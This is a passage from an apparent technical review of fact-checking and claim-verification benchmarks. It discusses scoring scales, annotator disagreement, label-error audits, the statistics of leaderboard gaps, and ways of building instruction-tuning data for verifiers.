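VERITAS and FACT5 both use mean squared error, but the middle of the scale means something different in each. A FACT5 score of 3 means that fact-checkers know the statement to be half true, while a VERITAS score of 0 means that there is no way to tell whether the claim is true or false. VERITAS scores between 0 and either end of the scale represent degrees of uncertainty. Converting FACT5 scores to the VERITAS scale by arithmetic would therefore label statements known to be half true as uncertain.

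Rothermel and colleagues had four language models read each fact-checking article and score the claim. They averaged the scores, discarded claims on which the models differed by more than 1, and released equal numbers of claims with positive and negative integrity. In the finished benchmark, only 94 of the 25,000 claims have an integrity score in the uncertain middle band. Authenticity scores fall in that band much more often, in 2,591 of 12,019 cases.

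### Keeping annotators' disagreement

Annotators can disagree about a claim even when it concerns a single property. In *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers to turn about 11,000 yes-or-no search questions into claims, and other workers compared each claim with sections of a Wikipedia page. One claim is that sweet Italian sausage is the same as mild. According to the evidence, the difference is that the sweet kind contains sweet basil. Some people would call that a refutation, and others would say the two sausages are practically the same.

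Agreement was low, with a Fleiss' κ of 0.361. Workers were split between "supported" and "neutral" on 20,366 of the section-level tasks, between "refuted" and "neutral" on 10,778, and between "supported" and "refuted" on 6,248. They disagreed more often about whether the evidence was sufficient than about whether it supported or refuted the claim.

For 15% of the claims, some sections supported the claim and others refuted it, often because the answer depended on a place or time. For example, the claim that the legal drinking age is 18 is true in the United Kingdom but false in the United States.

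For the 2021 release, Thorne and colleagues reduced the workers' answers to single labels with a statistical method called MACE and dropped the 5% of annotations that were most uncertain. AmbiFC, the version of the dataset that Glockner and colleagues published in 2024, treats the disagreement as information instead. Its models learn from the spread of the workers' answers, known as a soft label. If three out of five workers choose "refuted" and two choose "neutral", the training target is 0.6 and 0.4. The loss is

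L = −Σ q_k log p_k

where q_k is the share of workers who chose label k and p_k is the probability that the model gives it. A model that matches the workers exactly has a loss of 0.67. If it gives "refuted" a probability of 0.99 and "neutral" 0.01, its loss rises to 1.85. Training on the majority label has the opposite effect: the loss is 0.51 at a probability of 0.6 and only 0.01 at 0.99, so the model learns to be certain about a claim that divided the workers.

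*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) tested soft labels on three datasets of images and text. Models trained on soft labels were at least as accurate as models trained on single labels, and the KL divergence between their predictions and the distribution of human answers was on average 32% lower. These experiments were not specific to claim verification.

However, a three-to-two vote doesn't show whether the claim is ambiguous, or whether two workers lacked some background knowledge or were careless. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023) found that individual annotators could recognise ambiguity when they judged whether one sentence follows from another, and that ambiguity explained much of their disagreement. This suggests asking each annotator which readings are possible. For a claim about the drinking age, "true in the United Kingdom, false in the United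 States" is more useful than an even split between "supported" and "refuted".

### The case for coarse labels

Annotators agree more often when the labels are few and broad. Zerong and colleagues had two annotators compare 50 health claims with 168 sentences of evidence, using six labels that included "partially support" and "partially refute". The annotators agreed on 58.3% of the pairs. Merging partial with full support and partial with full refutation raised agreement to 74.4%. HoVer's annotators also agreed far more often after its makers merged "refuted" with "not enough evidence".

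The same pattern appears in VERITAS. When people read the fact-checking articles and scored 204 claims, their scores matched the benchmark's integrity scores 97.5% of the time on a three-band scale, but 69.1% on a seven-band scale.

These figures are a good argument against a benchmark that tests distinctions its own annotators can't make consistently. But merging labels can never lower the percentage of matches, because every pair that matched before still matches. So the increase doesn't show that the merged labels describe the evidence better.

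Merging labels does not settle every disagreement either. Zerong and colleagues' annotators considered the claim that antibiotics speed up the healing of an infection, with evidence that "only 5 out of 100 benefit". One chose "partially support" because some patients benefit, and the other chose "undecided" because the benefit might be negligible. Their labels still differ after merging. In the Wikipedia data, combining "refuted" with "neutral" would likewise leave the most common kind of disagreement unresolved.

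Coarse labels also let researchers compare results across datasets, which is why Thibault and colleagues converted the labels. Researchers can do this without losing information if they publish the detailed labels and merge them only when calculating scores.

### What a tuned model learns about doubt

A model tuned on only "supported" and "unsupported" labels learns to treat a document that contradicts a claim the same as one that doesn't mention it. When the model is unsure, its only cautious answer is "unsupported", which a reader may take to mean "false". FEVER's three labels and AVeriTeC's four each include one for insufficient evidence, which gives a model examples of abstaining, though few of AVeriTeC's claims have that label.

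LIAR has no label for statements that can't be verified, so a model tuned on it is never trained to say that it can't tell. It may learn to answer "half true" for such statements, especially if its developers select models by squared error. Always answering "half true" on FACT5 gives a mean squared error of 2.2. Without web search, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 2.3 and Mistral 7B, a small open model, scored 3.7. These averages leave out the statements that each model called unverifiable. With a pipeline that searched the web, the errors fell to 1.3 and 1.6.

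A model's score also depends on how the benchmark treats abstention. Without search, Gemini called 61 of FACT5's 150 statements unverifiable and Mistral 78. The mean squared error excludes these answers, so a model can improve its score by calling hard statements unverifiable. The macro-F1 that Chowdhury and colleagues also report counts each of them as a mistake, because no statement has "unverifiable" as its correct label.

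VERITAS rewards a model for reporting its uncertainty accurately. Suppose a model believes with probability p that the correct score is +1 and otherwise that it is −1. If it answers s, its expected squared error is

p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)(−1 − s)²

which is smallest when s = 2p − 1. A model that is 75% sure should answer 0.5, for an expected error of 0.75, while answering +1 would give an expected error of 1. With accuracy as the measure, it would do best to pick the likelier verdict and show no doubt at all.

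Ordinary instruction tuning doesn't carry this reward over into training. The loss depends on the probability of the exact target text, so if the target is "1", it makes no difference whether the rest of the probability goes to "0.67" or to "−1". Developers would have to change the loss, or calculate an average from the probabilities the model gives each possible score. Soft labels have a similar problem when the model answers. A model may have learned to give "refuted" 60% and "neutral" 40%, but if it prints only the more likely label, the user sees only "refuted".

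## How many labels are wrong, and how many claims cannot be decided?

A benchmark label can be wrong even under the benchmark's own labeling scheme, for example when an annotator misses a sentence or misreads a number. Some claims also have no correct label, because it is unclear whom they are about or because careful readers interpret them differently. One 2025 audit estimated how many labels are wrong in grounded benchmarks, and another estimated how many claims in open benchmarks cannot be decided.

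### The labels that models dispute

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, drew examples from 14 grounded benchmarks. Eleven make up the current version of LLM-AggreFact, which includes RAGTruth, a set of model-written summaries and answers. The others were SciFact, HoVer and CoverBench. Filtering left 1,749 examples, split almost evenly between supported and unsupported. The examples they later read by hand took about four minutes each. At that rate, having two people read every example would have taken more than 230 hours, so they used language models to choose which ones to read.

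1. Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged every example and explained their verdicts. On 40% of the examples, at least one model disagreed with the human label.
2. Three LLM judges, all running on GPT-4o-mini, graded the dissenting explanations. One judge checked whether the explanation covered every part of the claim, another whether the verdict followed from the reasoning, and another whether each step was sound. Examples went forward only if all three approved, which left 344.
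3. Two annotators read each of these examples with the model's explanation. They recorded whether the reasoning was correct and whether anything about it was debatable. All five annotators were authors of the paper.

If neither annotator saw anything debatable in an example, it counted as mislabelled when both accepted the model's reasoning and as a model error when both rejected it. All other examples counted as ambiguous. The annotators initially agreed on only 52.4% of the examples, so they reviewed their disagreements to rule out mistakes. They ended up with 117 mislabelled examples, 159 ambiguous ones and 68 model errors.

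Of the 1,749 examples, 6.7% are mislabelled and 9.1% are ambiguous. Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and released the 1,590 unambiguous examples as ClearFacts and the 159 ambiguous ones as GrayFacts. When a model disputed a label and the three judges accepted its reasoning, the model was clearly wrong only about one time in five.

These problems are more common in some datasets than in others. In the sample from AggreFact-CNN, a dataset of news summaries, the annotators changed at least 14 of the 47 "unsupported" labels to "supported". Only one of the 90 examples from SciFact, whose original annotators had scientific training, was ambiguous.

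### Four kinds of ambiguity

Seo and colleagues sorted the ambiguous examples by the main reason for the doubt. About 2.5% fitted none of the four categories.

| Kind | Share | Document | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | Describes a fashion photographer called Richardson, without a first name | Terry Richardson is a famous photographer known for provocative shots |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | A spokesperson for the bookmaker Paddy Power calls an offensive tweet a joke and says "no offense was meant" | Paddy Power apologises for the tweet |
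| Knowledge | 20.1% | Lists the consonant ɲ in a table of the sounds of Araona, a language | Araona has the Spanish ñ |
| Numerical | 10.1% | Gives the average American man's weight as 197.9 pounds | The average is around 198 pounds |

Like the claim about Jack Nicklaus and the Masters, the Araona claim follows from its document only with the help of an outside fact. A benchmark could settle such cases by telling annotators whether outside facts count, but that instruction would not settle whether "it was a joke" is an apology. Most readers would accept the claim about 198 pounds. It is in GrayFacts because one annotator's doubt was enough to label an example ambiguous, so the 9.1% probably includes some claims that most people would find clear.

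### How far the error rate can be trusted

Seo and colleagues warn against applying their combined figure of 16% to the full datasets. Before the audit, they had Llama 3.1 405B read each claim without its document and discard any that seemed vague or impossible to check, which removed about 42% of the examples. One discarded claim was "Employees have 52 days to accept." It cannot be checked on its own, but in grounded verification the document would normally show which employees it means. In a test with 100 claims from each dataset, the filter kept 94 from REVEAL and only 15 from RAGTruth, which supplies more than half of LLM-AggreFact's test claims. The audit therefore provides little evidence about the labels on claims that can't be understood without their documents.

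Annotators also read only examples that a model had disputed, so any error that all four models shared with the original annotator is still in ClearFacts. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, gives a formula for this kind of selection, which he tested on ImageNet, a collection of labelled images:

θ = πc / f

Here θ is the share of wrong labels among the selected examples, π is the share in the whole set, f is the share of examples selected, and c is the share of all wrong labels that the selection catches. Of the ImageNet images that 66 classifiers all got wrong, 61% had wrong labels, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. These images made up 3.8% of the set, so c is 0.61 × 0.038 / 0.111, or about 0.21, which means the selection missed nearly four fifths of the wrong labels.

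In the audit by Seo and colleagues, θ is 117/344 and f is 344/1,749, so π = 0.067/c. The error rate is 6.7% if the four models and three judges caught every wrong label, 10% if they caught two thirds, and 13% if they caught half. The selection was looser than Guo's, because one dissenting model was enough to select an example, so it probably caught a larger share of the wrong labels. Seo and colleagues say that preliminary experiments found few problems in the examples they didn't inspect, but they give no number. Assuming the annotators were right, 6.7% is best read as a minimum for the filtered sample.

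The annotators may sometimes have been swayed by the persuasive explanation they read before deciding. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem. The study took 160 examples from each of four datasets, and two of the researchers judged those where a group of models disagreed with the label, without seeing the label or the models' answers. They found that 6.2% to 21.2% of the labels were wrong, depending on the dataset. The figure for VitaminC, the fact-verification dataset, was 8.1%, close to Seo and colleagues' result.

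In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) gave two reviewers the original labels and the reasoning of GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the reviewers couldn't agree, a five-way vote decided the label, and each model had one vote. This process changed 22 of the 235 labels in QAGS-C, a set of news summaries, and raised Gemini's accuracy by 8.5 points. Because the models could vote on their own answers, the revised labels can't give a neutral estimate of their accuracy.

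### What the corrections did to the ranking

Seo and colleagues ranked nine systems by macro-F1 before and after cleaning the data. The table gives the top six, with ranks in brackets.

| System | Before cleaning | ClearFacts | GrayFacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1) | 86.0 (1) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4) | 82.9 (3) | 8.7 |
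| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 (5) | 81.7 (4) | 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.9 (6) | 81.2 (6) | 7.5 |

After cleaning, MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth. Its half-point gap to fourth place is too small to mean much, but it went from leading o1 by 0.7 points to trailing it by 4.2. From the original scores, a reader could have concluded that a seven-billion-parameter model was at least as good as a much larger reasoning model.

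The GrayFacts scores explain part of this change. Seo and colleagues scored the systems against the original labels, and MiniCheck matched far more of them than o1 did. GrayFacts examples made up 9% of the uncleaned set, so this lead raised MiniCheck's score on that set by roughly two points relative to o1's.

The way examples were selected for GrayFacts seems to explain the low scores better than Seo and colleagues' suggestion that the benchmarks treat ambiguous cases differently. Every example is there because a strong model contradicted its label, so other strong models are likely to contradict it too. This would produce scores far below chance, like o1's macro-F1 of 9.4. Tossing a coin would give at least 33 on any mix of two labels.

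The selection also affects ClearFacts, because every corrected label changed to a verdict that one of the four screening models had given. Seo and colleagues left those four models out of the ranking for this reason, but they kept o1, which has the same developer as two of them, and R1-Llama, which is built on a relative of another. Nobody reviewed the labels that MiniCheck disputed and the four models accepted. The cleaned ranking is probably more accurate, but the method favours systems that resemble the screening models.

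### A few solved examples in the prompt

The scores in the table come from zero-shot prompting, where the model receives instructions but no solved examples. Seo and colleagues also tried few-shot prompting with nine solved examples, three each of supported, unsupported and contradicted claims. Some came from ANLI, a collection of difficult inference problems, and the others from data they had generated to train their own verifier, ClearCheck. The examples raised macro-F1 on ClearFacts for all but one model. GPT-4o rose from 83.3 to 87.3, Llama 3.1 8B from 67.2 to 73.9, and o1 reached 88.7, the highest score of any system. The choice of examples mattered little, since GPT-4o scored between 86.4 and 87.4 with four other sets.

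Some of the gain may come from the few-shot prompt's stricter instructions rather than its examples, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The zero-shot prompt lets the model accept a claim that the document strongly implies, while the few-shot prompt tells it to reject a claim if any of its information is missing from the document. Of the GrayFacts examples that depend on outside knowledge, o1 called 84% supported with the zero-shot prompt and 53% with the few-shot prompt.

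It does show that a new verifier can look better than it is when compared only with zero-shot models. This still holds for newer models. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) tested methods that break a claim into small facts before checking it. Plain few-shot prompting beat most of these methods on ClearFacts, with an F1 of about 86 to 88.

### Claims that cannot be decided

Nobody can check the claim "The senator said the earth is flat" without knowing which senator it means. Thibault and colleagues had eight annotators look for this problem in 1,230 claims from 29 datasets, about 42 from each. The annotators saw only the text of each claim and put it in one of three categories.

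- Feasible: the text contains enough to settle the matter. An example is the claim that Bill Clinton died by poisoning, since he is alive.
- Feasible with web search: something is missing, but a search could supply it. An example is the claim that a law lets people go for a run during Spain's state of alarm. The text doesn't name the law, but it is easy to find.
- Not feasible: the text is too vague even for a search. An example is the claim that COVID-19 cases are rising because testing is rising, with no place or date.

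Every annotator found at least half of the claims undecidable without search. For systems that can search, Thibault and colleagues required at least 75% of a dataset's claims to be feasible, a threshold they call generous. Only five of the 29 datasets met it.

| Result | Datasets |
|---|---|
| At least 75% feasible with search | FEVER, FEVEROUS, HoVer, FaVIQ, Climate-FEVER |
| Below 75%, health and COVID-19 | Check-COVID, CoAID, COVID-19-Rumor, COVID-Fact, ESOC Covid-19, FakeCovid, FibVID, MM-COVID, NLP4IF-2021, PubHealthTab |
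| Below 75%, politics | LIAR, LIAR-New, TruthSeeker2023 |
| Below 75%, mixed subjects | ClaimsKG, DeFaktS, IFND, MultiClaim, PHEME, Rumors, Snopes Fact-news, Twitter15, Twitter16, Verite, X-Fact |

FEVER and HoVer probably passed because their claims, written from Wikipedia, make sense without context. Politicians and social media users assume that their audience knows the context, so their claims lose information when a dataset leaves it out. LIAR supplies some of this context, such as the speaker's name, and a system that uses it may decide more claims than the annotators could. The audit didn't include AVeriTeC, whose annotators add missing context to each claim.

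The result for any one dataset is uncertain. With 42 claims, a measured share of 75% has a margin of error of about 13 points, so a dataset near the threshold could fall on either side. The annotators also disagreed about 23% of the claims that more than one of them read (κ = 0.52). A majority vote wouldn't settle this, because one annotator who thinks of two plausible readings can show that a claim is undecidable even if the others missed them. Thibault and colleagues therefore averaged a low estimate of the feasible share, which counted disputed claims as infeasible, and a high one, which counted them as feasible. Many datasets had a large share of infeasible claims even on the high estimate. GPT-4o-mini, which judged 300 claims per dataset, was usually more lenient but led to similar conclusions.

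Thibault and colleagues also had GPT-4o verify claims from these datasets with web search. It did better on datasets with more feasible claims (a correlation of 0.56). But the feasibility of an individual claim barely predicted whether GPT-4o would label it correctly, with a macro-F1 of 51.4 where guessing gives about 50. A system can match the label of an undecidable claim by luck, by assuming the right context or by remembering the answer.

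Matches of this kind add noise to comparisons. If two equally good systems take a test of 1,000 claims and guess independently on the 250 that are undecidable, the guesses alone will make their scores differ by more than a percentage point about a third of the time.

### What a two-point gap means when 7% of labels are wrong

Suppose that a benchmark has 1,000 claims with two possible labels, and that 70 of the labels are wrong. System A matches 800 labels and system B matches 780, so A leads by two points. Let w_A and w_B be the number of wrong labels that each system matches. Correcting the labels takes w_A points of credit from A, but it also gives A credit for the other 70 − w_A claims, where its answer differed from a wrong label and was therefore right. The same happens to B, so for a test of N claims

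corrected gap = measured gap − 2(w_A − w_B) / N

| Wrong labels A matches | Wrong labels B matches | A, corrected | B, corrected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 85.0% | 81.0% | +4.0 |
| 15 | 15 | 84.0% | 82.0% | +2.0 |
| 25 | 15 | 82.0% | 82.0% | 0 |
| 30 | 15 | 81.0% | 82.0% | −1.0 |

A's lead disappears if A matches ten more wrong labels than B, a difference of 1% of the test. At the extremes, the corrected gap could be −12 or +16 points.

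Wrong labels do much less harm if they are unrelated to the systems' mistakes. A system with true accuracy a would then have a measured accuracy of 0.07 + 0.86a. A perfect verifier would score only 93%, and a true gap of 2.3 points between two systems would shrink to about two points. The systems would keep the same order, except for chance variation.

But a system's mistakes can be correlated with the label errors, particularly if it was trained on labels from the same annotators. Nahum and colleagues compared nine models on their four datasets before and after correcting the labels. DeBERTa-v3, a small model they had trained on other examples from these datasets with the original labels, fell from second place to eighth, while GPT-4 rose from third to first. GPT-4 helped choose which labels to review, so its rise may be exaggerated, but DeBERTa-v3's score also fell, from 0.84 to 0.80 on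 a scale where 0.5 is chance.

Chance alone could also produce a gap of nearly two points between two verifiers on ClearFacts. Seo and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 gave the same verdict on 85.3% of its 1,590 examples. Only the other 14.7% can contribute to the gap between their accuracies, so the margin of error for that gap is about 1.96 × √(0.147 / 1,590), or 1.9 points. A two-point gap would only just exceed it, and the actual gap in macro-F1 is 0.6 points. In *SEVA* (2026), a verifier improved by 4.1 points on ClearFacts after reinforcement learning, well outside this margin. But the share of its answers in an invalid format also fell from 28% to under 1%, so some of the gain may have come from formatting.

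A larger test reduces the role of chance but does not correct wrong labels. The gaps at the top of the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard have become small. In November 2026, the six best published systems had average balanced accuracies between 77.8 and 79.5. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, report 79.51 for their company's checker and 79.45 for the best of the six, with a margin of error of about one point either way, and treat the two as tied.

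A single test claim can change the overall average by more than the 0.06-point lead. Each of the eleven datasets counts equally, and AggreFact-CNN has only about 56 unsupported test claims, so getting one more of those right adds about 0.08 points to the average. The new checker's largest advantage is on this dataset, where it scored 76.45 and its closest rival 67.6. Without AggreFact-CNN, the rival would lead by 0.8 points. Seo and colleagues changed at least 14 of 47 "unsupported" labels in this dataset, so the order at the top may depend on labels that need checking.

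### Reading 25 right answers and 25 wrong ones

Thibault and colleagues recommend "Evaluation Quality Assurance", in which researchers examine their test data and scoring method before drawing conclusions, and describe the result in the paper, even if only in a paragraph. The minimum is to read 25 random examples that the system got right and 25 that it got wrong, comparing the input, output and label of each. Thibault and colleagues also recommend using numerical tests to check, for example, whether keywords or dates predict the labels, and stating any problems the checks couldn't rule out.

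The 25 wrong answers are likely to reveal a label problem. If a system is right about 85% of claims, and 7% of the benchmark's labels are wrong for unrelated reasons, its measured accuracy is about 80%. About 30% of the answers marked wrong are actually right, so a sample of 25 should contain seven or eight of them. That is enough to suggest a label problem but not to measure the error rate, because the margin of error on the 30% is about 18 percentage points either way.

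The 25 right answers are much less informative about labels. Only 1.3% of the answers marked right are wrong answers that match a wrong label, so a sample of 25 has a 28% chance of containing at least one. The right answers are still worth reading because they can show that the system reached a correct verdict for a bad reason.

Reviewing only the claims on which two systems disagree is a more efficient way to compare them, since the other claims can't affect the gap in accuracy. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 on ClearFacts, that would be about 234 examples, fewer than the 344 the annotators read in the original audit. The reviewers should see neither the benchmark's label nor the systems' answers, as in the audit by Nahum and colleagues.

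## How is claim verification turned into instruction data?

To turn a list of claims and verdicts into an instruction dataset, developers must write the instruction, choose the evidence that goes into the input, and supply the response that the model should learn to give. They do this in four main ways, which differ most in how the label is determined.

| Method | Starting material | What decides the label |
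|---|---|---|
| Fill in a template | Claims with verdicts | The original annotator or fact-checker |
| Have a stronger model write examples | Claims or documents | The request made to that model, or another model's check |
| Insert errors | Correct statements about a document | Whether the statement received an error |
| Link documents | Wikipedia pages | Whether a page is missing or a detail has changed |

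### Filling in a template

FactLLaMA uses the simplest method. Cheung and Lam searched Google for each claim, discarded results from fact-checking sites, and joined the instruction, the remaining evidence and the claim into one input, with the fact-checker's label as the target response. They write that they also removed pages published before the fact-checking site recorded the claim, but they presumably meant after, since a fact-checker could only have used the earlier pages.

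They then tuned the seven-billion-parameter model with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. This cut the memory needed from 64 to 16 gigabytes, so two consumer graphics cards were enough.

Search results helped even less on LIAR, the PolitiFact dataset, than on the Snopes claims. F1 was 0.122 before tuning, 0.300 after tuning on the claims alone and 0.304 with search results. The untuned model was close to guessing, with an average recall of 0.326 on the three Snopes labels, where guessing gives 0.333, and 0.207 on LIAR's six, where guessing gives 0.167. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning what the labels are called and how often each site uses them. Search may have had little effect because the pages left after filtering contained little about the claims, or because the model learned to ignore them. The experiment doesn't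 separate these explanations.

### Having a stronger model write the examples

A teacher model is a stronger model whose outputs are used to train another. Unlike fact-checking archives, it can produce as many examples as the developer wants, with equal numbers for each label.

Choi and Ferrara (2024), in *FACT-GPT*, used teacher models for claim matching, the task of finding social media posts that repeat a claim fact-checkers have already debunked. They collected 1,225 false claims about COVID-19 and asked each of three teachers to write three tweets per claim: one that would make the claim true if the tweet were true, one that would make it false, and one that would do neither. In one tweet supporting the claim that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals, the author is now "a walking Bluetooth signal". Each teacher produced 3,675 tweets.

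The test set pairs real tweets with the same pool of debunked claims, and crowd workers labeled the pairs. The table gives the accuracy of Meta's Llama 2 7B, a small open model, after tuning on each teacher's tweets.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| Tweets by GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.56 |
| Tweets by Llama 2 70B | 0.68 |
| Tweets by GPT-4 | 0.73 |

The choice of teacher model made a large difference. The small model trained on GPT-3.5's tweets did about as well as always answering that the tweet supports the claim, which is correct for 53% of the pairs. When trained on GPT-4's tweets, it beat GPT-4 itself, which scored 0.63 without tuning. GPT-4 was still better at recognising tweets that contradict a claim, with an F1 of 0.51 against 0.46, but these make up only 7% of the test pairs and so have little effect on accuracy.

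The labels record how a tweet relates to a claim. The fact-checkers had already judged the claims false, so the model learned nothing about how to make that judgment. The test reuses the training claims, so it doesn't measure how well the model would match tweets to unseen claims.

*MiniCheck* uses a more elaborate method for grounded verification, designed to produce documents in which no single sentence settles the claim. For example, if the claim is that Jack Nicklaus won the Masters six times and was 23 when he first won it, no single sentence in the document should establish both facts.

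1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into facts, here the six wins and the age.
2. GPT-4 writes two sentences for each fact that support it only in combination. For the wins, these could be "Nicklaus earned the green jacket six times" and "The green jacket goes to the winner of the Masters". For the age, they could be his date of birth and the date of his first win.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all four sentences in its own words without stating the conclusions. This document supports the claim.
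4. GPT-4 writes further documents, each with one of the four sentences left out. A separate check by GPT-4 keeps a document only if the remaining sentences no longer establish the fact.
5. The facts are recombined into smaller claims, and each is paired with every document.

Two facts give three possible claims (the wins, the age, or both), and pairing these with up to five documents gives up to 15 pairs. The complete document supports all three claims, while each of the other four supports only the claim that doesn't need the missing sentence, so the full set has seven supported pairs and eight unsupported ones. The same claim appears with both labels, so neither its wording nor the document's topic reveals the answer.

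Documents written this way can sound artificial, so *MiniCheck* also starts from human-written ones. GPT-4 summarises each third of a document in a sentence. The method then deletes the sentences of that third one at a time and has a model check which parts of the summary the remaining text still supports. It also pairs the summary with the other two thirds, which often partly support it.

The final training set has 14,000 of these synthetic examples and 21,000 of the ANLI inference problems. Seo and colleagues reverse the two numbers, but Bespoke Labs' model card for the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck matches the original paper. That larger version uses new synthetic examples written by Llama 3.1 405B.

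The original MiniCheck, with 770 million parameters, reached an average balanced accuracy of 74.7 on LLM-AggreFact, the grounded benchmark described earlier, compared with 75.3 for GPT-4. Checking the whole test set cost $107 with GPT-4 and $0.24 with MiniCheck. A model of the same design tuned on all 163,000 ANLI examples scored only 61.4, but the 13-point difference reflects both the synthetic data and the choice of harder ANLI examples. AlignScore, an existing verifier, shows the effect of the synthetic data more clearly, since its score rose from 70.4 to 72.7 after further tuning on the 14,000 synthetic examples alone.

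### Inserting errors into correct statements

FEVER's annotators altered true claims by hand to make false ones. Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) automated this in *InFi-Check*, where the model that inserts an error also records what it did. The procedure has five stages.

1. Language models write a claim of several sentences about a news or encyclopaedia article, and rewrite it until the article supports it.
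2. A model lists the sentences in the article that support each sentence of the claim.
3. Given a type of error to introduce, a model analyses the original sentence, plans the change and writes a justification.
4. It writes the altered sentence.
5. The pipeline assembles a target response with the wrong sentence, the evidence, the error type, the justification and the corrected sentence.

Bai and colleagues use nine strategies covering six types of error. The examples below apply one strategy per type to this statement: "The mayor proposed the bus lane. After the authority opened it, rush-hour journey times fell by 20%, and the authority expects passenger numbers to rise."

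| Error type | Strategy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | Turn a forecast into a fact | Passenger numbers rose. |
| Entity | Swap a name or thing | The mayor expects passenger numbers to rise. |
| Circumstance | Swap a time, place or condition | Journey times fell by 20% at weekends. |
| Co-reference | Merge two sentences under one subject | The mayor proposed the bus lane and opened it. |
| Discourse link | Reverse a cause or sequence | The authority opened the lane because journey times had fallen. |
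| Extrinsic | Add an unsupported detail | The lane cost £2 million. |

Each claim appears once in its original form and nine times with an inserted error, so the 15,660 training examples come from about 1,566 claims, and only one in ten is correct. Human annotators checked 100 examples and judged 95% of the inserted errors valid. The original claims need a separate check of whether the models that wrote them stayed faithful to the articles.

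Bai and colleagues tuned two eight-billion-parameter models on this data and tested them on 519 manually verified examples from the same pipeline. The better one, based on Alibaba's Qwen3, reached a balanced accuracy of 92.3 across the error types. The best prompted model, GPT-4o with one solved example, reached 64.7. GPT-4o missed every discourse-link error, a category where the tuned models had the obvious advantage of training on hundreds of examples.

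The tuned model's lead over GPT-5 almost disappears on naturally occurring errors. On FRANK, whose human annotators labelled the mistakes of real summarisation systems with the same error types, the tuned model scored 77.2 and GPT-5 scored 76.5. On six datasets with only supported and unsupported labels, the tuned model averaged a macro-F1 of 83.7, up from 72.5 before tuning. MiniCheck averaged 81.4 and GPT-5 averaged 85.9.

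The tuned models might have learned to recognise the style of the models that wrote the errors. To test this, Bai and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2, which wasn't used to create the training data, insert errors in a new test set. The tuned Qwen3 model scored 81.5, down from 92.3, while the best prompted model scored 45.3. The drop suggests that the style of the original error writers helped somewhat, but the tuned model kept most of its advantage. The new test used the same nine error strategies, so FRANK is a better test of how the model handles other kinds of mistakes.

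### Building claims from linked documents

Seo and colleagues found that MiniCheck 7B was much weaker than larger models on examples from HoVer and CoverBench, which often require several reasoning steps. They built ClearCheck to close this gap. Its training claims link several Wikipedia pages, as HoVer's do, but Llama 3.1 405B wrote them.

The model extracts a fact from a Wikipedia page, generates a question about it, and answers the question from another page. For example, it might extract the fact that computers can execute programs from the page on computers, then generate a question about what a program is. It would find on the page on computer programs that a program is a set of instructions in a programming language. After several rounds, the model has a chain of facts, each supported by a page, and writes a statement that combines them. Removing some of the pages or changing a detail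 in the statement produces an unsupported statement.

Seo and colleagues tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 57,000 ANLI examples, and then on those plus 25,200 of the new ones. The target was either a verdict or a chain of reasoning with a verdict, both written by the 405B model. Scores were about the same for both formats. The table gives macro-F1 on parts of ClearFacts, their cleaned benchmark.

| System | HoVer | CoverBench | All of ClearFacts |
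|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned on ANLI only | 75.6 | 58.5 | 81.1 |
| ClearCheck (ANLI and linked documents) | 81.0 | 66.0 | 83.8 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 74.9 | 59.3 | 81.2 |
| o1 with solved examples in the prompt | 85.3 | 75.1 | 88.7 |

ClearFacts contains 281 examples from HoVer and 238 from CoverBench, so the gains correspond to roughly 15 and 18 more correct answers. Chance could account for much of either gain, but both are in the same direction. The CoverBench gain is more informative because HoVer's claims also come from Wikipedia pages, whereas CoverBench includes tables and specialist documents. ClearCheck also had 44% more training examples than the model it was compared with, so adding 25,200 ordinary examples to that model's data would have made the comparison fairer.

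The benefit seems limited to claims of this kind. On the six datasets that Bai and colleagues used, which mostly contain simpler claims, ClearCheck averaged 79.4, two points below MiniCheck.

### A worked case: FMDLlama

For *FMDLlama*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) combined two sources and used the template method to build what they describe as the first instruction dataset for financial misinformation.

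The first is Fin-Fact, a set of 3,369 financial claims that Rangapur, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected from PolitiFact, Snopes and FactCheck.org. It has 1,262 true claims, 1,462 false ones and 645 labelled "not enough information". The second, Financial Truth Guard (FinGuard), contains real and fake news articles about financial markets. Liu and colleagues took 2,500 of each.

The two sources have different templates, closely paraphrased here.

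| Part | Fin-Fact | FinGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Use the contextual information to label the claim 0 (False), 1 (True) or 2 (Not Enough Information), and explain the choice. | Label the text 0 (Fake) or 1 (True). "Answer directly without explanations." |
| Answer format | "Prediction:" with the label, then "Explanation:" with the reason | Not specified |
| Input | Claim, claim summary, contextual information | Text of the article |
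| Target response | Label and explanation from the dataset | Label |

Liu and colleagues removed the Fin-Fact entries that had no explanation and split the rest into training, validation and test sets. The training and validation sets became the instruction dataset, FMDID, and the test set became the benchmark, FMD-B.

| Source | Training | Validation | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin-Fact | 1,562 | 391 | 1,304 |
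| FinGuard | 2,900 | 600 | 1,500 |

The benchmark therefore consists of more claims and articles from the same collections. It measures how well a model can reproduce the collections' labels, a narrower ability than detecting financial misinformation in general.

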